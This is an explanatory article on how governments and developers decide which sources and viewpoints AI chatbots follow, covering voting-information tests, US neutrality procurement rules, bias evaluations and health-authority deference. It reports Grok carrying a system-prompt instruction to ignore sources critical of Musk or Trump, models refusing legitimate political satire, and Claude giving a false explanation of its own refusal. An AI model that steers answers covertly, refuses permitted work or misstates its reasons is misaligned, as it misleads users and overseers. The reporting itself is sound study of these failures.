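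The chatbot also described Trump's July order on the Smithsonian mainly as a directive about signs on pavements. It omitted the order's finding that the institution's leadership "cannot be trusted to tell America's story with honesty and gratitude". The restriction to official sources doesn't explain the omission, because the order is an official document. An instruction may have caused it, or the system may have retrieved the wrong passage.

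### Voting rules and the case for official sources

Official sources are strongest on questions like the deadline for registering to vote, because the election authority sets the deadline and a newspaper or blog can only repeat it. Chatbots with access to the open web make a surprising number of mistakes on such questions.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services before the November 2026 midterm elections: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search. It took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters type. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Some errors were trivial, but 5.9 percent of all answers could have led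 someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found similar problems in a test for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. In June 2026 they put questions about voting in ten states to six models and checked the answers against official election sources. They reached five of the models through interfaces for developers, which may lack safeguards that the consumer products have. They chose the states partly because the rules there had recently changed or might soon change, so these were hard cases. Of the answers in English, 12 percent were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16 percent left out something a voter might need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5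 did best, with 89 percent accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61 percent, and twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. Muse Spark was also the only model they tested through its consumer chatbot. That makes its score hard to compare with the others, but it does suggest that consumer products have problems of their own.

The same models rarely endorsed false claims. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked them leading questions about topics like voting machines and noncitizen voters, no model endorsed the false claim in more than 4 percent of its English answers. So chatbots with web access did fairly well on the kind of question that America.gov sometimes refused, and worse on the practical details for which an official list seems most useful.

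The benefit of such a list is harder to judge. In the Washington Post investigation *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for more than 3,000 guides and found that errors often came from unreliable websites, which seemed to be partly AI-generated. A closed list would exclude those sites, which is one argument for it. Adding good information alongside them hasn't been enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply trusted election data, but ChatGPT still listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri.

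On the other hand, de la Fuente and colleagues found that the models they tested already cited mainly government sources for ordinary voting questions, and they found no clear link between what a model cited and whether its answer was right. A model can find the correct official page but miss the exception that applies to the person asking, or it can find last year's version of the page.

The list also has to include the right authority. In the United States the states run elections, and the States United Democracy Center calls a state's official election website the best source for voters. It found that AI services directed people to those sites less than half the time. A chatbot limited to federal sources would have trouble giving an Ohio voter the state's deadline. Language is another problem. In the test that Gardner describes, 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal,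 an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. When the Spanish answers cited an official source, only 15 percent of those citations led to a page in Spanish. A chatbot limited to official sources would have no Spanish page to cite where officials haven't published one.

### Britain's GOV.UK Chat

Britain started earlier and with a narrower set of texts. GOV.UK Chat answers from the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's main website, on matters such as taxes and permits. In January 2024 the Government Digital Service, which runs the website, published the results of its first pilot as *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*. Nearly 70 percent of users found the answers useful, and just under 65 percent were satisfied with the experience. But the service concluded that the answers were less accurate than people expect from GOV.UK, and it found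 a few cases in which the chatbot had made things up despite its restricted sources.

The pilot used a model from 2023, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of a chatbot built today. It also found that some users played down or dismissed the risk of a wrong answer because they trusted the GOV.UK name, and that finding may be less dated. America.gov has the same problem. It advises visitors to double-check important information, but people who come to an official site to avoid searching other websites may not want to, and from 2027 a mistake could end up in their passport application.

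## The US neutrality rule and tests of political balance

The federal rule on buying language models is a viewpoint rule that requires models to meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Unlike America.gov, it has no list of approved sources, and vendors may train their models on any texts they like.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means not slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas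 such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model drew popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers with the wrong race or sex. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third asserted that nobody should "misgender" a person, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Buyers of any political view would want the historical errors in the first example corrected. The third example is a dispute about values with a silly premise, and its neutral answer is harder to identify.

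### What vendors must hand over

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set out the details of the neutrality rule on 11 December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum usually known as M-26-04. It covers any language model an agency buys, however the agency uses it. It exempts national security systems but encourages compliance there too. Agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence, but they should check those models before using them.

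Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product), guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough for complaints. Large developers already publish most of this.

An agency that wants more information can ask for the system prompt, the types of output that filters restrict, the results of bias tests, and details of any training done outside the United States. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government. That would cover China's standard and, on a literal reading, a Californian law. Under the memorandum, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

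Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement procedures, which must include a way for their own users to report violations. New contracts must make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order also makes the vendor pay to remove the model if it hasn't corrected the violation within a reasonable period. Someone outside government who got a slanted answer from a public chatbot could write to the vendor's inbox, but the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The order has no end date, but the memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget director extends it.

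### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, shows how the rule appears in an actual contract. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant part. It excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, because the department hasn't yet worked out how to apply the rule to research.

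The attached clause requires vendors to test for systematic bias, using pairs of opposed prompts where feasible, and to check each year that the system still complies. Vendors must also give advance notice of changes to training data or filters that could affect accuracy or neutrality. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level.

If the department "reasonably determines" that a vendor has materially failed to comply, it may notify the vendor in writing. The vendor then has a set period to submit a plan and carry it out at its own expense. If that fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations, or terminate the contract.

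The clause is less clear about who writes the tests. It refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which could mean that the vendor drafts them, that the department does, or that this was still undecided when the letter was sent. Unlike China's standard, the clause also sets no pass mark, so a vendor has to guess how much imbalance an official will consider material.

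The Energy Department's clause is also stricter than the order. The order bans judgments that developers encode intentionally, and it lets a vendor comply by disclosing them, for instance by publishing the system prompt. In principle, a company could sell the government an openly progressive or openly conservative model. The clause removes that option. Unless the user asks for a particular perspective, answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whether or not the developer intended it.

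Nobody could comply with that sentence literally, because a truthful answer about the 2020 election disadvantages the viewpoint that it was stolen. The same clause also requires factual, accurate outputs, but it doesn't establish which duty prevails when the two conflict. The vendor has to rely on the official being sensible enough to put accuracy first.

### Who decides what is partisan

Someone has to decide which judgments are partisan, and the order already settles some cases. It gives no example of a conservative dogma, and its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Both concepts are politically charged, but they also involve empirical questions. Researchers have sent employers identical CVs under different names to see whether race affects who gets an interview. A truthful answer to a question about discrimination in hiring should describe those experiments,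 but a hostile official could read it as DEI.

The budget office may have noticed the problem. Its version of the neutrality principle repeats the order's wording but leaves out "such as DEI", and the wording of the Energy Department's clause favors neither party. This makes the rule look fairer, but it also gives more discretion to whoever enforces it. A later administration could keep the same wording and apply it to different views that it considers dogma.

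Companies complained from the start that they did not know how to comply. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (October 2025) described this as still unclear. The memorandum partly addressed the problem by listing the documents to submit. But it did not define a partisan judgment, so a vendor can submit all of them without learning whether its model qualifies.

On the constitutional question, the order says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market, but that, as a buyer, it has a duty not to purchase models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This argument has considerable merit. An agency ordering a chatbot for pensioners can specify its languages and tone, so it can surely also specify that the chatbot shouldn't campaign, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract.

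The argument is weaker where a federal purchase also affects the developer's other customers. Developers usually train one model and sell it to everyone, and the order covers how a model was developed as well as how it behaves in a federal office. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may set conditions that define a programme it funds, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. That case concerned grants for fighting HIV, so its application to software purchases is uncertain. The Energy Department's clause looks safer because it covers only systems supplied under the contract, and a vendor could probably satisfy it with a separate system prompt for government customers.

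The buyer's argument does not support a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposal that would cover AI products sold to the public. In July 2026 the FTC, which polices deceptive business practices, invited comments on the proposed policy statement. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company could break the law by steering answers towards objectives that users did not request and would not reasonably expect. Disclosure could protect the company, but only if it was prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect from the product.

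Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, objects that the FTC cannot determine whether a model's outputs are true and that the First Amendment bars it from trying. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* criticises the statement for repeatedly imagining companies that plot to indoctrinate people with progressive ideology. The FTC has a reasonable point about hidden steering, since a customer who buys a research assistant doesn't expect it to promote an agenda. But an agency can't prove that a company distorted an answer without first deciding what the undistorted answer was. That is easy when the question is the height of a mountain, but when it is about "historical injustices", the FTC's own example, the government would be choosing which texts to judge answers against.

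### Rules the developers write for themselves

Developers decide the same matter privately, for far more people than the federal government employs. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI released the 2025 version, it explained that models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should default to objectivity.

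*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the spec's rules with the level of authority of each. "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" are both user-level rules, which rank below the company's own limits. Users may override them, for example by asking for a one-sided essay. The rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline and is subject to OpenAI's safety rules.

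Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out a similar standard called even-handedness. Claude should keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, stay factually accurate, use neutral terms where it can, and give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. On request, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, well enough that people who hold them would recognise their position. Anthropic puts these instructions in the system prompt and also trains Claude to follow them by rewarding answers that fit a list of character traits. One of those traits is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that *Claude's Constitution*, the longer statement of values behind this training, directly shapes how Claude behaves.

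The two companies differ more in what they count as a failure than in their aims. OpenAI treats voicing a political opinion as a kind of bias. Anthropic mainly measures whether opposed requests get equally good help, so Claude can do well while writing fiercely partisan essays for both sides. Both standards also use terms that require judgment. Anthropic has to decide when a consensus exists and which views fall outside "most". OpenAI has to decide which viewpoints are "legitimate", since its definition of one-sided coverage applies only where several legitimate viewpoints exist.

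Outsiders have a limited say in these decisions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, but says the studies don't yet reflect broad perspectives. Business customers have more influence over the models they use. Anthropic's standard covers its own platforms, and a company that builds on Claude through the developer interface can configure it to reflect other values, within the usage policy.

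Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic drew attention to its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Wanting to keep federal customers may have influenced the timing, but it can't explain the whole policy, because Anthropic had been training for some of these traits since early 2024.

The clearest example of a company's own rule going wrong comes from Elon Musk's xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, to ignore all sources mentioning that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company removed the instruction.

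This was an unusual source policy because it excluded texts for their conclusion. It ruled out careful investigations along with gossip, but allowed articles praising Musk's honesty. One employee could impose it on every user, but users quickly exposed it because xAI hadn't instructed Grok to hide its prompt. If the company had trained the same preference into the model, users might have noticed only that Grok seemed to favor its owner. The federal order would be awkward to apply to this episode. The instruction looks like an intentionally encoded partisan judgment, but a vendor could argue that it was readily accessible to the user because anyone who asked could read it.

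### How a paired-prompt test works

Testing is needed to tell whether a model follows the rules. A paired-prompt test gives a model the same request about two opposed parties, views or countries and compares the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic* illustrates the method with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of Americans. The tester asks the model to argue that the act strengthens healthcare and, separately, that it weakens healthcare.

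A second model then grades both replies. In Anthropic's version, it mainly rates even-handedness, which is whether the replies have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also checks whether each reply acknowledges the other side and whether the model being tested refused. The pair would score badly if the case for the act ran to three detailed paragraphs and the case against it was a few bullet points, or the reverse, so the grader doesn't have to judge which side is right about health insurance.

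That last feature is both the test's attraction and its main limitation. Suppose one reply claimed that the act had halved deaths from cancer, and the other that it had doubled them. Both claims would be false, but the pair could still get a high score if the replies were equally long, equally confident and apparently equally well supported, because the grader compares them only with each other and not with the mortality statistics.

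Truthful answers can also fail a paired-prompt test. One prompt might ask for the evidence that fraud decided the 2020 election, and the other for the evidence that it didn't. The evidence heavily favors the second position, so an honest model will have much more to offer in that reply, and a grader looking for similarly strong evidence in both should mark it down. Paired prompts suit disputes about values, such as how much the state should spend on insurance for the poor, but when the dispute is about evidence, somebody has to check the answers against it.

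The choice of pairs also matters, because a test with two sides leaves out any third view. For example, an American who wants a single public insurer might agree with a Republican that the Affordable Care Act weakens healthcare, but for quite different reasons.

### What the evaluations found

Anthropic's test of November 2025 used 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97 percent), followed by xAI's Grok 4 (96 percent), Claude Opus 4.1 (95 percent), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94 percent), OpenAI's GPT-5 (89 percent) and Meta's Llama 4 (66 percent). Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view in 46 percent of its replies, the highest rate of the models tested. It refused 5 percent of requests, while Grok 4 refused almost none.

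Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, so the model graded its own replies as well as those of competing models. To check the results, Anthropic had other models regrade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. Agreement between models is mildly reassuring, though they may miss the same problems. The biggest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

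The companies' percentages are less comparable than they appear. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably change the scores. The test prompts were all single questions, mostly about American politics.

The scores have barely changed since. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic still checks for political bias before releasing models, including in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. With so many models scoring in the mid-90s, the test can still identify a bad one but is of little use for ranking the good ones. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions, so rivals and critics can rerun the test or write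 a harder one.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user complains that "our country is being invaded", and in the charged liberal version, the user calls the border policy racist. Answers can match the user's tone, but their facts and coverage should stay the same across all five versions.

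The grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. It gives an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, while charged prompts produced more, especially liberal ones. All these models are now at least a generation old.

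OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because the total includes nonpolitical answers, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas, and OpenAI itself attributes it partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. More importantly for source policy, the evaluation excludes web search, so an instruction like Grok's, which changes the sources a model will use, might not change the score.

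OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its least biased model, and a month later Anthropic's test placed it fifth of six models. Both results can be right, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its own earlier models and measured something different from Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. A federal agency that asks vendors for their bias tests will therefore receive scores it can't compare, since each company chose its own questions, grader and definition.

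### Requests to criticise governments

A model can be fair to Democrats and Republicans and still treat the king of Thailand differently from the king of England. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models, one of them Meta's, for such differences. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. According to Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), the Board documented an existing problem, while the FTC's proposal relies on speculation about companies with an ideological agenda.

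In March 2026 the Board put seven requests to each model about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The main result comes from two of the requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused these 34 percent of the time for the restrictive countries and 14 percent for the freer ones.

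The average hides very different models. These are the rates that the Board gives for eight of them:

| Model | Refusals, freer countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

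Each percentage is based on roughly 200 requests. For several models, the figures don't match the Board's separate table on Taiwan, apparently because some rows have the wrong names, but they do match for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

That model had scored 94 percent in Anthropic's test of even-handedness. The Board used a plain system prompt instead of Anthropic's own, which may explain part of the contrast, but the larger reason is probably that the two tests measure different things. DeepSeek's two Chinese models refused about as often as the American Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so Chinese regulation can't be the only cause of the refusals.

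The Board found a strong association between restrictive speech laws and refusals, but did not identify a cause. Some results are consistent with the laws being the cause. Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting the monarch in almost all of its replies about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Other results are harder to explain this way. Turkey counts as restrictive because it enforces such laws, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 produced every flyer requested against President Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four free countries. Models may have learned from their training data that certain subjects are delicate, or developers may have trained them to be careful with anything that could get a protester arrested.

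Protecting protesters would be a decent reason to refuse. It explains refusals to write flyers better than refusals to write limericks, and most models did refuse flyers more often. But the Board sent its requests from Australia, where satirising a foreign king is legal, and a refusal there applies the king's law to people who don't live under it. Someone planning a protest in Bangkok is also likely to have better information about the danger than the model has.

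The results for the other five requests were mixed. For both groups of countries, models refused 41 percent of requests for a yes-or-no opinion on a government and more than nine in ten requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, but less likely to give good reasons to join a protest against the restrictive ones. They often cited the danger to protesters, and seldom any merit in the government.

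The federal neutrality rule probably wouldn't cover most of this. It bans only judgments that developers encode on purpose, not habits that a model picks up from its training data. An agency can ask what a vendor changed to satisfy a foreign regulator, but the vendor could truthfully answer "nothing" and still supply a model that won't mock Xi Jinping. The Energy Department's clause covers unintended bias, so it could be used to detect such a habit if the test suites include foreign governments as well as American parties.

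The Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or official pressure has caused a refusal. Users can't rely on the model's own explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer about Erdoğan, it replied that it could not target specific world leaders and that this applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". But it made all five flyers the Board requested about Trump and all five about King Charles.

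## Health authorities as the approved source

Health authorities are an obvious choice for an approved source because they employ experts, publish their advice, and are well known. They can still fail in two ways. The World Health Organization (WHO) made an honest mistake about how Covid-19 spreads and took well over a year to correct it fully. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on autism and vaccines in November 2025 on a politician's orders, which looks like capture. The difference matters because some safeguards against honest error make capture worse.

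### Covid-19 on YouTube and Facebook

In 2020 YouTube banned videos that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities on the treatment, prevention, diagnosis or transmission of Covid-19. Susan Wojcicki, its chief executive at the time, told CNN that anything against WHO recommendations would break the rules. YouTube usually gave a warning for a first offence and removed a channel after three strikes within 90 days.

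These were rules for users' posts, not for AI answers, and ChatGPT didn't exist yet. But a developer who tells a chatbot to follow the WHO is betting, as YouTube did, that the authority will be wrong less often than anyone else.

The WHO was wrong about airborne spread. On 28 March 2020 it announced on Twitter, as a fact, that Covid-19 was not airborne. It believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground. In July, 239 scientists publicly asked health authorities to accept that people could also catch it from much smaller particles that hang in the air. The WHO replied within days that it couldn't rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. Its public advice did not describe this kind of spread plainly until the end of April 2021, and did not use the word "airborne" until that December. In 2024 the WHO published new terminology for diseases that spread through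 the air.

The dispute was partly about the word "airborne", which specialists in infection control reserved for diseases such as measles that travel a long way and need special precautions in hospitals. But it also had practical consequences, because people wipe surfaces if they're worried about droplets and open windows if they're worried about aerosols. The WHO's mistake seems to have been honest. It started from a long-established view and slowly changed its advice as the evidence against that view grew.

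Read literally, YouTube's rule would have banned a June 2020 video in which a physicist urged schools to open their windows because the virus was airborne. YouTube may never have removed such a video, since its published examples of banned claims were cruder, such as that the virus wasn't contagious or couldn't spread in certain climates. A chatbot under the same rule would have had less discretion than YouTube, which could leave a video up. The chatbot would have had to reply to anyone who asked whether the virus was airborne, and the approved answer was that it wasn't.

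Facebook's policy on the origin of the COVID-19 virus was stricter than the WHO's own position. In February 2021, after consulting the WHO and others, Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made. That same week the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that all hypotheses about its origin remained open. Facebook dropped the ban on 26 May 2021, citing the continuing investigations, although nobody had proved the claim by then.

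YouTube retired its last separate Covid-19 rules in December 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that YouTube would let people return if it had closed their channels under Covid-19 or election rules that no longer applied. Alphabet also complained that the Biden administration had pressed it to remove posts that broke no rule. A pilot programme opened the next month, but returning users had to start new channels. Alphabet made this offer to a Republican-led committee under a Republican president, so it is poor evidence that YouTube had come to see deferring to health authorities as a mistake.

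In September 2021, when YouTube extended its rules to other approved vaccines, it removed the channel of Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. founded. In February 2025, Kennedy became US health secretary, with authority over the CDC.

### The CDC's new text on autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC told readers that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* now claims that this position is not evidence-based, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", and that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. The agency also removed scientific reviews of vaccines from its website, according to *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University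 of Minnesota. The new text cites no new research, according to a news report carried by TribLive.

The CDC's argument is more skilful than a plain falsehood. It cites official reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and concludes that nobody may say vaccines don't cause autism. But a shortage of studies on one vaccine isn't evidence of harm. Under its new standard, the CDC also couldn't say that vaccines don't cause left-handedness. David Mandell, who directs an autism research centre in Philadelphia, told KFF Health News' *What To Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism* that science cannot prove a negative.

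The wider evidence against a link between vaccines and autism is very strong. In Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics says that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, with over 5.6 million participants in seven countries, have found no link. A 2019 study followed more than 657,000 children and found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

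The CDC left some of that evidence on its page. A heading still reads "Vaccines do not cause Autism", followed by an asterisk. Further down, the agency reports that official reviews found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, with a high strength of evidence. It then disputes the studies behind those reviews for several paragraphs.

The asterisk originally led to a footnote saying that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, had backed Kennedy's confirmation after Kennedy promised not to remove such statements. In July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote with one saying that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. It changed nothing else, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). Cassidy called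 the edit a sign of good faith and agreed to support the nominee for CDC director, but he still considers the page wrong. In early September 2026 the page still had the heading, key points and new footnote.

This is a discouraging example of contesting an approved source. More than 300 autism researchers objected through their coalition, but the main critic to win any change was a senator whose vote the administration wanted, and he got only a footnote. The new footnote arguably makes the page more misleading, because the old one at least gave the reason the heading contradicted everything around it.

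### Who changed the page

Kennedy told the New York Times that he personally ordered the change. CDC officials quoted in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* attributed it to political appointees at the health department, who had not consulted the relevant staff. KFF Health News reports that nobody asked the CDC's group on developmental disabilities. It is less clear who drafted the wording. Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link* reports that the department's spokesman did not answer when a reporter asked who had been involved, but said the site now reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

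Kennedy may sincerely believe the new text, but it wasn't an honest error like the WHO's, because the CDC's scientists hadn't reached a mistaken conclusion. Kennedy, a long-standing campaigner, went around them and published his campaign's claim under the agency's name. An elected government can reasonably decide which vaccines to recommend, but it can't settle by order whether they cause autism. In August 2026, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's research had not yet produced evidence of a link, while the administration was already carrying out Trump's order to change the childhood vaccines.

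### What the new text does to readers

Robert Böhm, a social psychologist at the University of Vienna, led an experiment on this, published in *Science* in April 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the team divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One read the CDC's old text, one read the new text, and a control group read neither. All three then rated their agreement with statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale. The control group allowed the team to tell whether the new text had frightened people or the old one had reassured them.

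According to LISAvienna, a life science organisation in Vienna, people who read the new text thought side effects were more likely, worried more about safety and were less willing to get vaccinated. The effect was similar whatever their politics. The University of Copenhagen (2026), where one of the researchers works, reports that these readers were also more open to conspiracy theories and to the selective use of evidence.

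Readers also trusted the CDC less, but they still took on its doubts, which suggests that a captured authority can keep influence even as it loses credibility. The experiment measured intentions after a short text, and parents also talk to doctors and to each other, so the effect on actual vaccinations could be smaller. It could also be larger for parents who see the claim repeatedly.

### What a deferential chatbot would have to do

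Models that rely on their training mostly get this question right. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested several, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on eleven myths. Every model rejected every myth, even when the user posed as a convinced believer, and medical experts rated the answers as accurate. The answers were hard to read, especially Claude's, which suited an academic audience. But those three models came out before November 2025, so their training data came from a time when the CDC still agreed with other health authorities.

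Retrieval can undo this. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) gave models articles about disputed and endorsed Covid-19 treatments and found that their answers took on the slant of the retrieved articles. This result fits the earlier experiments in which models accepted altered clinical trials.

The closest thing to a test of the rewritten page is *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Céline Gounder, a doctor who reports for CBS News, asked the official chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects and found a mixture of right and wrong answers. Her test can't isolate the effect of the rewrite, which would require asking one system repeatedly whether vaccines cause autism, first with the old page and then with the new one. No such experiment seems to have been published.

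A system told to defer to the CDC would probably retrieve only a few passages of the page. If it retrieves the heading, it will answer that vaccines do not cause autism. If it retrieves the key points, it will answer that this claim lacks evidence. If it retrieves the section on MMR, it may give a fairly accurate summary of the reviews or a list of complaints about them, depending on where the passage is cut. The footnote is at the very bottom, so the system could easily miss it. Two users could therefore get opposite answers from the same approved page.

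A system that read the whole page could repeat the CDC's main message, which is misleading, or rely on the heading, which the rest of the page contradicts. It could also refuse to answer, or break its rule and use what it learned in training. Its developer wanted none of these. A developer who wrote "follow the CDC on vaccine safety" in 2024 was trying to keep anti-vaccine claims out. Since November 2025, the same instruction has let one in without any change to the chatbot.

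Medical tools for professionals can restrict their sources without relying on an official list. UpToDate, a reference work used in many hospitals, has an assistant that answers from articles its editors have approved. OpenEvidence, a competitor, draws on medical journals, including some that license their articles to it. Kennedy's rewrite would reach UpToDate's answers only if the editors accepted it. This offers real protection, but it requires trusting a company's editors, whom most patients have never heard of.

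### The case for deference

Still, it isn't sensible to leave everyone to weigh the evidence alone. Most people can't interpret a cohort study, and those who can don't have time to read dozens of them. In early 2020 hundreds of Iranians died of methanol poisoning amid rumours that drinking alcohol protected against Covid-19. A chatbot that repeated only what the WHO said that spring would have been wrong about aerosols, but it wouldn't have recommended drinking alcohol to prevent infection.

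Open sources carry far more falsehood than health agencies do, and chatbots pick some of it up. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test from February 2025 in which five chatbots answered 250 questions, and experts found about half of the answers problematic. The chatbots almost always sounded certain and refused only twice. They did worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, and best on vaccines and cancer. The vaccine result weakens the case for relying on health authorities a little, since a rule of following the CDC would now do the most damage on that topic. For questions about stem cells, a list of good official sources might help a great deal.

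Deference also matters because so many people are undecided. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that by April 2025, 63 percent of American adults had heard the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but fewer than 5 percent thought it definitely true. Most chose "probably true" or "probably false". Parents who endorse false claims about vaccines are twice as likely to delay or skip their children's vaccinations. A trusted authority can do these people a lot of good, or a lot of harm if it is captured.

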